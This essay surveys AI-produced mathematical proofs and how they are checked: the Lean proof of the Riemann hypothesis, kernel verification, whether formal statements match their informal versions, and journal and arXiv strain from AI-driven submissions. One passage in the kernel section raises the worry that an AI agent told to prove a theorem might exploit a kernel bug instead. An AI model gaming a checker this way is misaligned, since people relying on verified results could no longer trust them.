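On 6 October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot posed in 2002. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which a solver gives each item one of k colours. Each rule links two items, and the colour of either one determines the colour the other must have. The conjecture is that, for large enough k, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which some colouring satisfies nearly all the rules from puzzles in which every colouring breaks nearly all of them. (A fast method for an NP-hard problem would give fast methods for thousands of others that nobody knows how to solve quickly.) The conjecture matters because it implies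 that standard approximation methods are the best possible for many practical-looking problems. One is Max Cut, the problem of splitting the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A fast algorithm from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing any more is NP-hard.

The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. On the night of the release she read the paper and texted her impressions to Aaronson, her husband, who published them the next day. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code here is a way of writing a short message as a much longer string that a reader can check by looking at only a few symbols. A noise test compares the symbol at one position with the symbol at a slightly altered position.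 Specialists already had the "long code" and the "short code" for such arguments, but she described the new one as "some crazy recursive construction" and "alien craziness".

She was much less impressed by the writing. The citations were often irrelevant, and she found the paper impossible to read without AI help. To get precise claims about a central component, she had to ask Astra, which put them together from pieces scattered through the text.

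These impressions were formed on the first night, before anyone had understood the paper. A Lean proof removes doubt about correctness, but not about how original the code will seem once people understand it. Still, Moshkovitz knows the existing codes as well as almost anyone, and she had reason to want the proof to come from her own approach, so her verdict is good evidence that AI has now done what Hairer had not seen it do in February.

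It is weaker evidence against the August essay. A new code built to prove one theorem is an idea but not yet a conceptual framework. It would start to look like a framework if other people or systems used it to prove results its inventor did not have in mind.

Some mathematicians expect people to keep building theories. Yu Deng, who also won a Fields Medal in July, predicted at the prizewinners' press conference that people would supply new theories and frameworks while AI did the technical details, and that people would keep redefining what counts as a detail. When Understanding AI asked Tsimerman whether theory-building might stay beyond AI, he answered that people had said similar things before, first that AI could talk but would never do mathematics, then that it could do contest problems but never research. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI thinks the evidence so far fits either outcome.

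Theory-building might be different for at least one reason, which Borretti himself calls probably the best argument against further AI progress. Developers can train a model on proofs because a computer can check them, but it can't check whether a definition will still be useful in twenty years. The Unique Games proof weakens this argument, since a system aiming at a checkable target seems to have come up with a new concept on the way. Moshkovitz still suspects that a more natural proof exists, using what she calls the half space code. She also imagines a future that would be "heavenly" for mathematicians with creative ideas that AI could check and carry out, which requires people to keep having ideas that AI lacks.

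## Whether machine checking can replace the referee

A computer can now confirm that a proof is correct before anybody understands it. The most striking example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It says that, apart from a well-understood series of exceptions, every zero of the function lies on the line of complex numbers with real part 1/2. As Andreas Maier explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), this gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

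### A proof without a paper

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, posted a four-page note on his website. It announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis and its generalization to related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code, with 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files.

In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) reports Levent Alpöge's explanation that written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. According to Fukui, Alpöge also admitted that he had not yet mastered all the mathematics surrounding the argument. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge's note at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. In it, Alpöge expects that the proof "will be massively simplified, likely immediately".

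A journal editor would have had nothing to send to a referee. Instead, people with large enough computers began checking the code within hours. One of them was Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who also edits a number theory journal. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records what he did that day:

1. He compiled the code, so that Lean processed every file and would have stopped at any step it could not verify. There were no errors.
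2. He listed the axioms behind the five main theorems. Lean accepts an axiom without proof, so a dishonest author could simply declare the Riemann hypothesis to be one. The theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms.
3. He compared his copy of Mathlib with the official one, byte for byte, in case somebody had altered a definition in the library.
4. He ran every file through Lean's kernel again. He also exported the whole proof as a single file of about 62 gigabytes and gave it to kernels that other people had written. One of these, nanoda, accepted it after 28 minutes. Another, con-leche, needed just over three.
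5. He took a short file that states the five theorems without proving them and relies only on Mathlib, and used con-leche to confirm that Alpöge's code proves exactly those statements.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated most of this from Alpöge's original archive. Rubinstein's page *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes one further check, a search of the code for commands that would let an author assume something without proving it. He found no errors either. Both men ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and Claude had helped to write the proof. The checks need not be circular, because the verdicts come from programs that anybody can run again on a public file. Dozens of people compiled the code themselves.

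The next day, without any journal's involvement, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the statement and the proof were correct. Their joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), is endorsed by the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, and by the Mathlib Initiative, which supports the library.

Checking a proof written for people is very different. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that attempts to prove the same hypothesis. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours. Masullo considers the draft far from ready. Somebody will have to decide whether each problem is a slip, a gap Masullo can fill or a fatal error, as referees have always had to do.

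Alpöge was nearly right about the simplification. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a new version that proves the same five theorems in 112,827 lines, about 76,000 of them code, making it roughly 150 times shorter than the original. A human referee would have had to start again after such a complete rewrite. Rubinstein reran his checks, and by the next day six kernels had accepted the new version. Fukui notes that the people who posted it warn that "No mathematician has read it through".

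### What the kernel guarantees

If Lean's kernel works properly, every theorem it accepts follows from the axioms. But kernels have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar produced a Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. According to the conjecture, if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Kumar's proof was wrong and exploited a bug, but both Lean's kernel and the independent checker nanoda accepted it. Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, describes the case in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a post on the blog Machine Logic. He writes that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had let through.

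This is awkward for anyone who relies on several kernels agreeing, as the people who certified the Riemann proof partly did, though by November they had something better. In *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO recalls that few serious bugs turned up for years, until AI models became very good at finding them. Some people also feared that an AI agent told to prove a theorem might look for a kernel bug instead. Breitner has never seen an agent do so unasked, but he concluded that Lean needed a kernel that had been proved reliable.

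The result was con-leche. Claude wrote it and a formal proof of its consistency under Breitner's close supervision. Consistency means that nobody can use con-leche to prove a contradiction, as long as the set theory that the proof relies on is itself free of contradictions. As Leonardo de Moura explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), the proof rules out programming mistakes in the kernel but not in the compiler that turns it into a working program. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and proved that this version, con-ron, follows the same method. The same bug is very unlikely to occur in both compilers.

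Some circularity remains, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent. A bug could in principle have hidden errors in both that proof and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But the two proofs are about completely different things, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if a bug hid errors in both without anybody noticing. It is much more likely that a referee will overlook an error in a long paper.

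### Whether the formal statement means what it should

A kernel can confirm that Alpöge proved something, but people must decide whether it was the Riemann hypothesis. Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard had published four questions that people should ask before they believe that a theorem is correct because Lean has checked it. They appear in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

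1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that formal statement?
4. Does the proof rely on a bug in the kernel?

The joint statement about the Riemann hypothesis answers the questions one by one. Computers can do most of the work on questions 2 to 4, although it may take a powerful one. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for anything until the company lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

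Question 1 is harder to delegate. Buzzard gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so this is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, and somebody could easily disprove it and wrongly announce that Fermat's Last Theorem is false.

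An expert can spot that mistake in seconds. Other statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. A proposed formal version of the Hodge conjecture, another of the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problems, needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib just to state the conjecture. Axiom Math's statement of the classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-generated library. These include the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases that fit no general family. In November, Buzzard had not met anybody who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence for the statement being right is that Axiom's code proves it. That is reasonable, since a wrong list of groups would probably have made the theorem false, but it is still an odd way to check a definition, because some mistakes would make the theorem easier to prove.

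OpenAI's October release included 290 theorems with Lean code, and Buzzard counts around 38 for which the code never states the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorem in these cases, but a reader who sees a Lean file attached to a paper could easily assume that it does.

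The Riemann hypothesis was much less of a problem, because mathematicians had written and checked the formal statement long before anybody had a proof. In Mathlib's version, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2.

The condition that s is not 1 is there because Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Mathlib's version does, and nobody chose that value deliberately. Fukui recounts how Buzzard and Ellenberg noticed that an early version of the definition depended on it. If the value had been zero, 1 would have counted as a zero off the critical line, and the formal "Riemann hypothesis" would have been false. Anybody could have disproved it, and the kernel would have correctly accepted the disproof. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll worked out that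 the value is about −0.98, so the early definition was harmless, but only by luck. The current definition excludes s = 1 explicitly.

Sutherland found another way to guard against such mistakes. Robin and Lagarias had each shown that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to an inequality about the sum of a number's divisors, and others had already formalized these equivalences. Sutherland connected them to Alpöge's theorem. A reader who distrusts Mathlib's definition of the zeta function can look at the inequalities instead, which do not mention zeta or its zeros.

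### Five tasks of a referee

Fukui divides a referee's work into five tasks. The referee checks whether the argument has gaps (correctness), whether the paper proves what its introduction promises (fidelity), whether the result is new and matters (significance), and whether other mathematicians can read and use the paper (understanding). The fifth task, credit, is indirect. By helping to decide what journals publish, referees influence who gets jobs, grants and prizes.

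In his view a kernel does the first of these tasks completely, the second in part, and the remaining three not at all. It confirms that some statement has a proof, and another program can confirm that this is the statement people agreed on, but neither can check whether they agreed on the right one. For the Riemann hypothesis these limits hardly mattered at first, because nobody needed a referee to say it was important. But the proof still has to be understood, and people have only begun that work. Gamburd, who does not object to formal proofs as such, borrows an image from Henri Poincaré to say that a certificate shows "that the route is not blocked, and nothing else".

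Fukui's division usefully separates what referees do badly from what they do well. Greiffenhagen's interviews suggest that checking a proof takes most of a referee's time, and that even careful referees skip parts of it. A proof assistant's kernel would do this checking for them. But it would not affect most decisions at the top journals, which reject most papers for not being interesting enough before anybody has checked the proof.

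The tasks are also hard to separate in practice. A referee who works through an argument to check it will notice if the author has left out a citation, explained the hardest step badly or proved something already known. First Proof's referees found such faults in AI solutions that were correct. If referees no longer have to check the argument, they may not read closely enough to notice these faults.

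### The magic-square paper

Fukui's experience shows what formalization can do for a proof that is wrong. In 2026 he submitted a long paper to a number theory journal, arguing that nine different square numbers cannot form a 3 × 3 magic square, in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to the same total. Whether they can is a well-known open problem. The journal returned the paper without a full review. The reviewer explained that claimed proofs of this problem nearly always contain a subtle mistake, and that few number theorists would agree to look for it. The reviewer said that if Fukui believed the argument, he should formalize it in Lean with AI agents.

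The advice may have been a polite way to get rid of him, but he took it. He had never written any Lean, and AI agents wrote most of the code over the following months. His argument went step by step through the number of different primes that divide the entries of the square, counting only primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Lean accepted the cases with up to two such primes, but not the general step.

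At that step, the manuscript had relied on the fact that certain polynomials are not squares of other polynomials, but it needed the stronger claim that their values are never square numbers. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of any polynomial, but at t = 0 it equals 1, which is a square number. To formalize the step, Fukui had to state the stronger claim as a separate assumption, and he then saw that his sixty pages contained no proof of it. Lean did confirm that the theorem follows from the assumption.

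The reviewer had been right about the paper without knowing where the mistake was. The author found it himself, so no referee had to spend time looking for it. Whoever takes up the problem next can start from one clearly stated assumption without reading the sixty pages.

This is only one case, and Fukui has a personal stake in it. He is a forensic psychiatrist with no position in mathematics, he has had several papers rejected, and he used Claude to search the literature and to draft and check the essay telling the story. But he admits in the essay that he can no longer blame his failure on being an outsider. He also wonders whether dozens of people would have lent their computers to the Riemann proof overnight if an unknown author had posted the same files.

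### What would be left for referees

The hope that machines would check proofs for correctness predates the AI systems that made it realistic. In a 2018 address, the mathematician André Joyal described Vladimir Voevodsky's plan for proof assistants and predicted that referees would no longer have to check whether a result had been proved. Their job "would be to decide if the result is interesting or not". Joyal thought this was a better job and expected publication to speed up. Charles-Albert Lehalle quotes the passage in *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?* (2026).

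Lehalle, an applied mathematician at the École Polytechnique near Paris, thinks much of refereeing is already about how authors approach a subject and arrange their reasoning, which is what discussions with referees usually concern. For one of his own papers, the argument was about whether to split it in two, and for another, whether to write it in the language of probability or of differential equations. Nobody questioned the proofs in either paper. Two papers by one author are limited evidence, but they fit what editors told Greiffenhagen about how they choose papers.

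Fukui expects the most important reviewing to happen before a proof exists. On this view, the people who wrote Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis unknowingly did the most important reviewing of Alpöge's theorem years in advance. He proposes a public registry of open problems with agreed formal statements, where anyone could submit a proof and a kernel would determine whether it was valid. The Formal Conjectures collection already does part of this and includes the magic-square problem.

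The proposal would suit famous problems, whose statements are settled and often short, but Fukui concedes that it would do little for ordinary papers. A mathematician usually works out what a theorem should say while proving it, so there is no statement to approve beforehand, and the author writes both the statement and the proof. Fukui thinks such statements deserve extra scrutiny, so somebody still has to read them.

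Tao believes that journals will still need human referees, because authors and their tools cannot make a community accept a result. Joyal disagrees with him less than it seems, since he proposed only to free referees from checking, not to abolish them. But Tao's argument shows only that people have to read a result and take it up, not that a journal must ask them to do so before publication. Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture won acceptance without a referee. After Alpöge's announcement, mathematicians began trying to explain the proof within days, though no editor had asked them.

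Those were two of the most famous problems in mathematics. An ordinary paper attracts much less attention, and its referee may be the only person outside the author's circle who ever reads it closely. Machine checking can therefore replace referees more easily for famous results, which others will examine anyway, than for papers that nobody else would read closely.

How much of this is a loss depends on what one wants from mathematics. Thomas Hales, whose proof of the Kepler conjecture a panel of referees could not fully verify, writes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that what matters to him is the subject's consistency and "its unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". A proof assistant's kernel serves that purpose better than a referee does.

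### Journal and prize rules

The existing rules assume that a proof comes with something for people to read. The *Annals of Mathematics* adopted a policy on computer-assisted proofs after the Kepler case. Under it, referees check the human part of a proof, which reduces the problem to something a computer can handle, in the traditional way. They may not check the computer part line by line, but they examine how the authors guarded against errors. Alpöge's release had no human part for a referee to check.

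Formal proofs also reverse the reasoning behind such a policy. In 2005 the computer calculations worried the referees, because nobody could be sure that the programs were right. A proof assistant's kernel can now verify the whole argument, and the accompanying written account may be less reliable than the formal proof, since it might not match the code.

The Riemann hypothesis is also one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems. According to Fukui, the rules the institute adopted in 2018 require publication in a qualifying outlet, a two-year wait and "general acceptance" by mathematicians. A note on a personal website and an archive of code would probably not meet the first requirement. The institute has been careful about the Navier–Stokes problem as well. Gamburd reports that, within a week of OpenAI's announcement, it said only that it was contemplating news that the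 problem had "apparently been settled".

Fukui considers the rules out of date for any problem with an agreed formal statement, because acceptance needed to be slow only while nobody could check correctness directly. He is right that two years of waiting will add almost nothing to confidence in Alpöge's proof. But the wait also gives mathematicians time to absorb a result and work out who contributed what, and a kernel helps with neither. The institute has used its judgement here before, when it offered Perelman the prize for preprints he never submitted to a journal.

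### How much mathematics a machine can check today

There is no reliable estimate of how much new mathematics can practically be checked by machine. OpenAI's October release gives a rough idea of what a rich company could manage. About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. The code left out the main theorem in around one in eight of the cases that Buzzard counted. If that proportion holds across the release, roughly two papers in five had a formal version of their main result.

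This figure could rise, since Buzzard's impression on Xena is that OpenAI published before some of the formalizations were complete. It also isn't typical of mathematics as a whole, because few mathematicians have OpenAI's computing power, and the problems the company gave its model were already precisely stated.

The subject of a paper matters as much as the author's budget. If Mathlib already contains the definitions, as it does for the zeta function, the formal statement may take only a few lines, and a referee who knows Lean can judge it in minutes. In areas that Mathlib does not yet cover, someone has to build the definitions first and someone else has to check them. AI agents have made the building much faster, but not the checking. In November, no person had yet gone through the 5,600 lines behind the classification of finite simple groups.

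## Whether journals and preprint servers can handle the volume

Even when a computer has confirmed a proof, somebody has to decide whether to post, referee or publish the paper. In 2026, authors submitted papers faster than the volunteers doing this work could handle them. The preprint server arXiv limited how many papers each person could submit, and several mathematical journals stopped accepting new submissions for three weeks.

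### How many papers arXiv receives

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016. The monthly figure took eight years to double, reaching 20,569 in September 2024, and then almost doubled again in two years, to 40,363. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), which reports these figures, also counts almost 9,000 support tickets that staff and moderators had to handle because of the latest month's submissions.

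These totals cover physics, computer science and other subjects as well as mathematics. 闻乐 (2026) reports that submissions in arXiv's artificial intelligence category have grown more than sixfold since 2024, while the other categories combined have roughly doubled. For mathematics alone, the best evidence is a pair of charts in Harlev's *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* (2026). Monthly submissions in the most affected fields, combinatorics and metric geometry, have almost doubled since 2025, which is faster growth than in arXiv as a whole. Algebraic geometry has grown less, but by August it seemed to be heading the same way.

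Harlev, a PhD student at Cornell, expects other fields to follow as the models improve. At a conference in early June, most people in Harlev's own field, the mathematics of queues, seemed to think AI could not yet solve the field's interesting problems. GPT-5.6 has since proved a fairly well-known conjecture in the field after a single prompt from Harlev.

Harlev doesn't know whether the extra papers are mostly poor or mostly good ones that people can now write faster, and thinks that in some ways it doesn't matter, because reviewers can't cope with either. The remedy depends heavily on which it is, though. Editors can filter out bad papers without losing anything, but if most of the new papers are correct and mildly interesting, any filter will throw away real mathematics.

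Preprint counts may also overstate the pressure on journals. In economics, *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) found signs of AI writing in 25–50% of working papers by the summer, and clear growth in their number. But it described the figures from journal editors and conferences as "a less dramatic story". Some authors presumably post papers that they never send to a journal, or have not sent yet.

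### arXiv's new rules

arXiv's moderators are volunteers with advanced degrees who check that a submission is in the right category and would interest researchers in the field. They do not referee it. Even this light check takes time, and Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small proportion of authors were using up much of it with large numbers of low-quality papers. Other people's papers could wait days or weeks as a result. arXiv complains in particular of thin papers on narrow questions and of "salami papers", in which authors slice one piece of research into several articles.

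arXiv has tightened its submission rules. Until January 2026, a new author could qualify to submit with an academic email address, but now an established arXiv author has to endorse every newcomer. In May, arXiv announced year-long suspensions for authors who submit AI output they have not checked. According to CERN Courier (2026), it acts only on "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that don't exist or a leftover note from the model to fill in the real numbers. After the suspension, some authors must get work through peer review elsewhere, usually three times, before arXiv treats them normally again. This requirement sends the authors whom moderators trust least to journals that are also short of reviewers.

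Experts on research integrity welcomed the suspensions but doubted that arXiv could enforce them at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). The rule also affects only careless authors, since anyone who deletes the model's notes and checks the references can submit as many AI-written papers as before.

The cap introduced on 1 October deals with those authors too. Each person may submit at most two new papers per calendar month in any category, and may have at most three active submissions at once. A paper that moderators reject still counts towards the monthly limit. Boboris calls the policy a "stopgap" while arXiv works out what to expect of authors who use AI and improves its tools.

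Submissions then rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This was 4.4% more than in September, compared with average growth of about 2.8% a month over the previous two years. One month is too little to judge by, and there might have been even more papers without the cap. But the cap's effect will probably be modest, since about 20,000 people submitting two papers each could have produced September's entire total. It can reduce the total only if a few people submit much of the excess, as Dietterich's remarks suggest, and do not get others to submit for them. The cap applies only to the person who submits the paper, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) points out, so members of large collaborations can take turns submitting.

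### Who loses from a cap

The cap of two papers a month allows 24 a year, far more than most mathematicians write. It will mainly affect people who use AI heavily, and some of them do good work. Prolific authors told Times Higher Education that their output had legitimate explanations. Someone who has solved ten small problems with AI now has to post the solutions over five months or combine them into fewer papers. Combining them may be better for readers, but waiting is risky because anyone with the same model could post a solution first.

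Authors without a university position or collaborators are worse off. They have no co-author who could submit for them, and two rejections shut them out until the next month. If they are new to arXiv, they also need an endorsement from an established author, who may have little time for a stranger's proof. A correct proof by an outsider will now take longer to appear. Outsiders can post their work on a personal website or in another repository, but fewer people will see it there.

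Submission caps are spreading anyway. Harlev points to new quotas at the machine-learning conference ICLR and the journal TMLR. The American Journal of Political Science's *New AJPS Submission Cap Policy* (2026) introduced a cap in November in response to AI.

### Six journals act together

On 19 October 2026 the journal *ESAIM: Probability and Statistics* stopped accepting new manuscripts until 9 November. In a notice from the journal's publisher, EDP Sciences, Sargsyan attributes the decision to a substantial rise in submissions across the discipline, caused largely by AI. The pause was part of a coordinated initiative with five other journals: the *Electronic Journal of Probability*, *Electronic Communications in Probability*, *Stochastic Processes and their Applications*, *Bernoulli*, and the probability and statistics series of the *Annales de l'Institut Henri Poincaré*. *ESAIM* still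 accepted revised papers and continued refereeing. Its editors planned to use the three weeks to review the journal's scope, its guidance on AI and ways of managing the volume.

*Bernoulli* announced its own pause on 20 October. In its November newsletter, the Bernoulli Society (2026) said the journal had acted in solidarity with the editors of the two *Electronic* journals and the *Annales*, to give them "breathing room" to think about AI policy. The pause is not evidence that *Bernoulli* itself had too many papers. Neither announcement included submission figures, so it is hard to say how bad the problem had become at any of the six journals.

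The two *Electronic* journals were especially exposed. They share an editorial board, according to the Institute of Mathematical Statistics, which co-sponsors them, and don't require authors to pay, so cost doesn't discourage submissions. *Electronic Communications* also specializes in papers of under 12 pages, the length at which First Proof found AI systems so capable.

Closing together made sense, because a journal that closed alone would have sent its authors to its nearest competitors. But three weeks is too short to clear a backlog, since many authors wait for the journal to reopen.

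The new rules at *Bernoulli*, set out in the Bernoulli Society's *Bernoulli Journal Information*, show what an editorial board could change in that time. For papers submitted from 8 November, authors may use AI, but they must fully understand what they submit and make it comprehensible to human readers. Every paper must include a statement of whether and how its authors used AI in finding the proof, writing and other tasks. Referees may use AI to examine proofs, check references and look for inconsistencies, as long as the tool keeps the manuscript confidential and doesn't train on it. They must tell the editors which tools they used, and rely on their own expertise to judge whether a result is new, important, interesting and well explained.

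These rules save referees some checking, but they do not limit the number of papers, and they give editors another statement to read with each one. They may discourage people who would be embarrassed to admit how little of a paper they wrote. But an editor learns very little from a vague disclosure, as Hadari and Koberda found with the paper one of them was asked to judge.

*Notes on Number Theory and Discrete Mathematics*, a small journal run by volunteers, closed to new papers from 1 December 2025 to 1 February 2026 because it had received more than its editors and referees could handle. Its announcement did not mention AI, which may not have been the cause (NNTDM, 2025).

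### How a backlog grows

Editors worry even about moderate growth in submissions because unreviewed papers accumulate. Suppose a journal has enough referees to review 50 papers a month, and monthly submissions double from 50 to 100. Every month 50 papers are left over, so after a year the backlog is 600. The referees need 12 months to clear it, so a paper submitted at that point waits a year before anyone starts to read it, and one submitted a year later waits two years.

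The editor can prevent this by rejecting half the papers on the basis of quick expert opinions, without sending them to referees. At five minutes per paper, opinions on 100 papers take about eight hours a month. Refereeing the other 50 at Greiffenhagen's average of eight to ten hours each takes 400 to 500 hours.

AI could instead make each paper quicker to referee. If it halves the work, the same referees can review 100 papers a month, up from 50. The table shows how much the outcome depends on when this happens and whether submissions keep growing.

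| What happens | Papers refereed per month | Backlog after a year | Wait for a new paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 50 | 600 | 12 months |
| Editors reject half the papers unread | 50 | None | None |
| AI halves the work from the start | 100 | None | None |
| AI halves the work only after a year | 100 | 600 | 6 months |
| AI halves the work from the start, but submissions double again over two years | 100 | About 230 | About 2 months, rising to 11 after two years |

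In the last case, the journal starts with no backlog, and submissions rise steadily from 100 to 200 papers a month. By the end of the second year, about 1,060 papers are waiting. So if submissions grew at arXiv's recent rate, halving the work would keep waiting times under a year for only about two years.

Rejecting papers unread also adds to other journals' workload, because authors submit them elsewhere. Suppose every journal in a field gets 100 newly written papers a month and can referee 50, and each author tries up to three journals. Each journal then receives about 240 papers a month, including those rejected elsewhere, and has to reject nearly four out of five unread. Half the papers are never refereed. Editors' quick decisions would matter far more than they do now, and editors with only a few minutes per paper would probably rely on the author's name.

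The illustration leaves out the difficulty of finding referees. Few people can follow a specialized paper, and they may be too busy to review it even if a report takes little time. More of them might agree if AI makes reports less of a chore, but nobody has measured this.

### What happened at a management journal

The management journal *Organization Science* has published a detailed study of how AI affects its submissions, but no mathematical journal has. Its editors analysed 6,957 submissions over five years, along with 10,389 reviews, and used the first two years, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, as a baseline. They used Pangram, a commercial detector, to estimate how much of each text AI had written.

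Submissions to Lamar Pierce's journal have risen 42% since ChatGPT appeared, while the quality of the writing has fallen quickly, according to WashU's *Analysis reveals AI’s impact on research, journals*, a summary of the editor-in-chief's account. The journal rejected most of the additional papers, many of them at the first screening. Manuscripts with very low AI scores were the most likely to be published, there or elsewhere. More than 30% of the reviews contained some AI writing. These reviews were harder to read and dealt more with theory and less with data.

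The study has a comparison group, but nobody assigned authors to use AI or avoid it, and people who lean on it heavily may have written weaker papers without it too. Other things besides ChatGPT's release also changed in those years.

The result only partly carries over to mathematics. The editors measured how well people wrote and how often they got published, and their field has no proof-checking kernel to verify the results of a badly written paper. An AI-written mathematics paper can be very unpleasant to read and still prove an important theorem, as Dana Moshkovitz found with the Unique Games paper. The detector would also miss a proof that AI found and a person wrote up, which is likely to become common in mathematics. And many of the submissions came from years when AI could write passable prose but couldn't do research.

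The finding about reviews is more relevant. If AI-written reports give mathematical editors equally little help, some of the time referees save will become extra work for editors. The incentives are similar too. Pierce does not blame young researchers for writing more papers when universities reward them for it.

### Screening papers and helping referees

Journals and conferences can use software to turn papers away before anybody reads them. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, ran Pangram on the submissions to its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. The organizers rejected 178 papers (18.4%) without review and asked for evidence of substantial human involvement in another 123. Rejecting about a fifth of submissions would help the journal in the illustration, but it would still have 80 papers a month to consider for 50 places, and the wait after a year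 would be about seven months.

AI detectors are also poorly suited to screening mathematics papers. *Bernoulli*, for example, allows authors to use AI, so finding machine-written prose in a paper does not settle whether the journal should publish it. Software that looks for missing citations or incoherent passages, as Tao suggests, would be more useful, because those are faults whether a person or a machine wrote the paper. But Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier that the hard part is testing and deploying such tools, because they soon go out of date as models improve and authors adapt.

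Using AI to help referees looks more promising. In a footnote in *Hostages*, Ernesto Mordecki (2026), a mathematician in Uruguay, states that it is "not feasible" to referee AI-written papers without AI. He gives no argument for this, but First Proof offers some support. Its thirty experts spent about 12 working hours on each short solution, counting eight hours a day, and no journal could gather thirty such experts every month.

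Some organizers have already gone beyond letting referees choose. AISTATS, a conference on statistics and machine learning, scheduled an AI review for release to authors alongside the human ones on 16 November. This is a sensible trial because authors can object to the AI's mistakes and people still make the decision. But busy referees may come to adopt the AI's assessment as their own. Authors could also revise a paper until the models that referees use find nothing wrong with it, which would make a clean report less informative.

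### Requiring formal proofs

A journal could refuse any paper that comes without a formal proof. Referees would no longer have to look for gaps, and papers with wrong proofs would never reach them. In the illustration, this might cut the work by more than half, since checking takes up most of a referee's time.

Requiring a formal proof with every submission would probably also favour the wrong papers, because a team with AI agents can formalize a proof much faster than a mathematician working by hand. The rule would exclude many good papers by people while letting in many correct but dull ones by machines. Requiring a formal proof only when AI found the argument would be fairer, though editors would again have to trust authors to disclose that.

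Authors could also send formal proofs to a registry instead of a journal. One registry, Palomar, already records mathematics that Lean has verified. A registry can accept any number of theorems because a program checks them, but the check doesn't show which ones are worth reading. Trombetti (2026) observes in *ProofForum* that the most valuable thing in a paper is sometimes an argument on page twelve that somebody later uses for a different purpose. Nobody will find that argument in a million lines of code unless someone explains it.

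A reader of the blog Proofs and Prompts who signs as Hume suggests combining a Lean certificate with a video. This would resemble a recorded version of Tao's expert talk, and hiring committees might well watch it. It would save journals little time, because watching an hour-long video for each of 100 papers a month takes 100 hours, and viewers could not ask questions.

### Reviewing in public

Marco Trombetti, a professor in Naples, built ProofForum with friends and colleagues as a public site for AI-generated proofs. Anyone can point out a gap, repair it, simplify the argument, say that the result is already known or vouch for the proof. The site is meant to show who did what, so checking counts as a contribution. It could also save computing power, since people would see which problems AI has already attempted and where it failed.

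Trombetti has posted AI-generated papers there that claim to solve problems from the Kourovka Notebook, a well-known collection of open problems in group theory. He has not checked every detail himself and says this is partly the point. The problem with this idea is that an unchecked proof that takes a few minutes to post may take days to read. The people who could read it are already behind with their refereeing, and some, like Ravi Vakil, refuse to check such proofs.

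Still, public review has one advantage over journals because not every paper has to be read. If ten experts need a lemma, one of them will probably check it, and the others can see that it has been checked. Papers that nobody needs can sit unread without delaying the rest. The site would work much better for storing proofs until somebody needs them than for certifying them all.

Another of the blog's readers, hopeful_mathematician, would go further and have journals publish only the tiny fraction of research that deserves a wide audience. Everything else would stay in repositories, and journals could easily handle the volume. Mordecki likewise expects preprints to matter more, and doubts that mathematicians can keep building careers on refereed articles. But limiting journals this way would require universities to judge people by something other than their publications, because authors otherwise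 have every reason to keep submitting.

### Paper mills with correct papers

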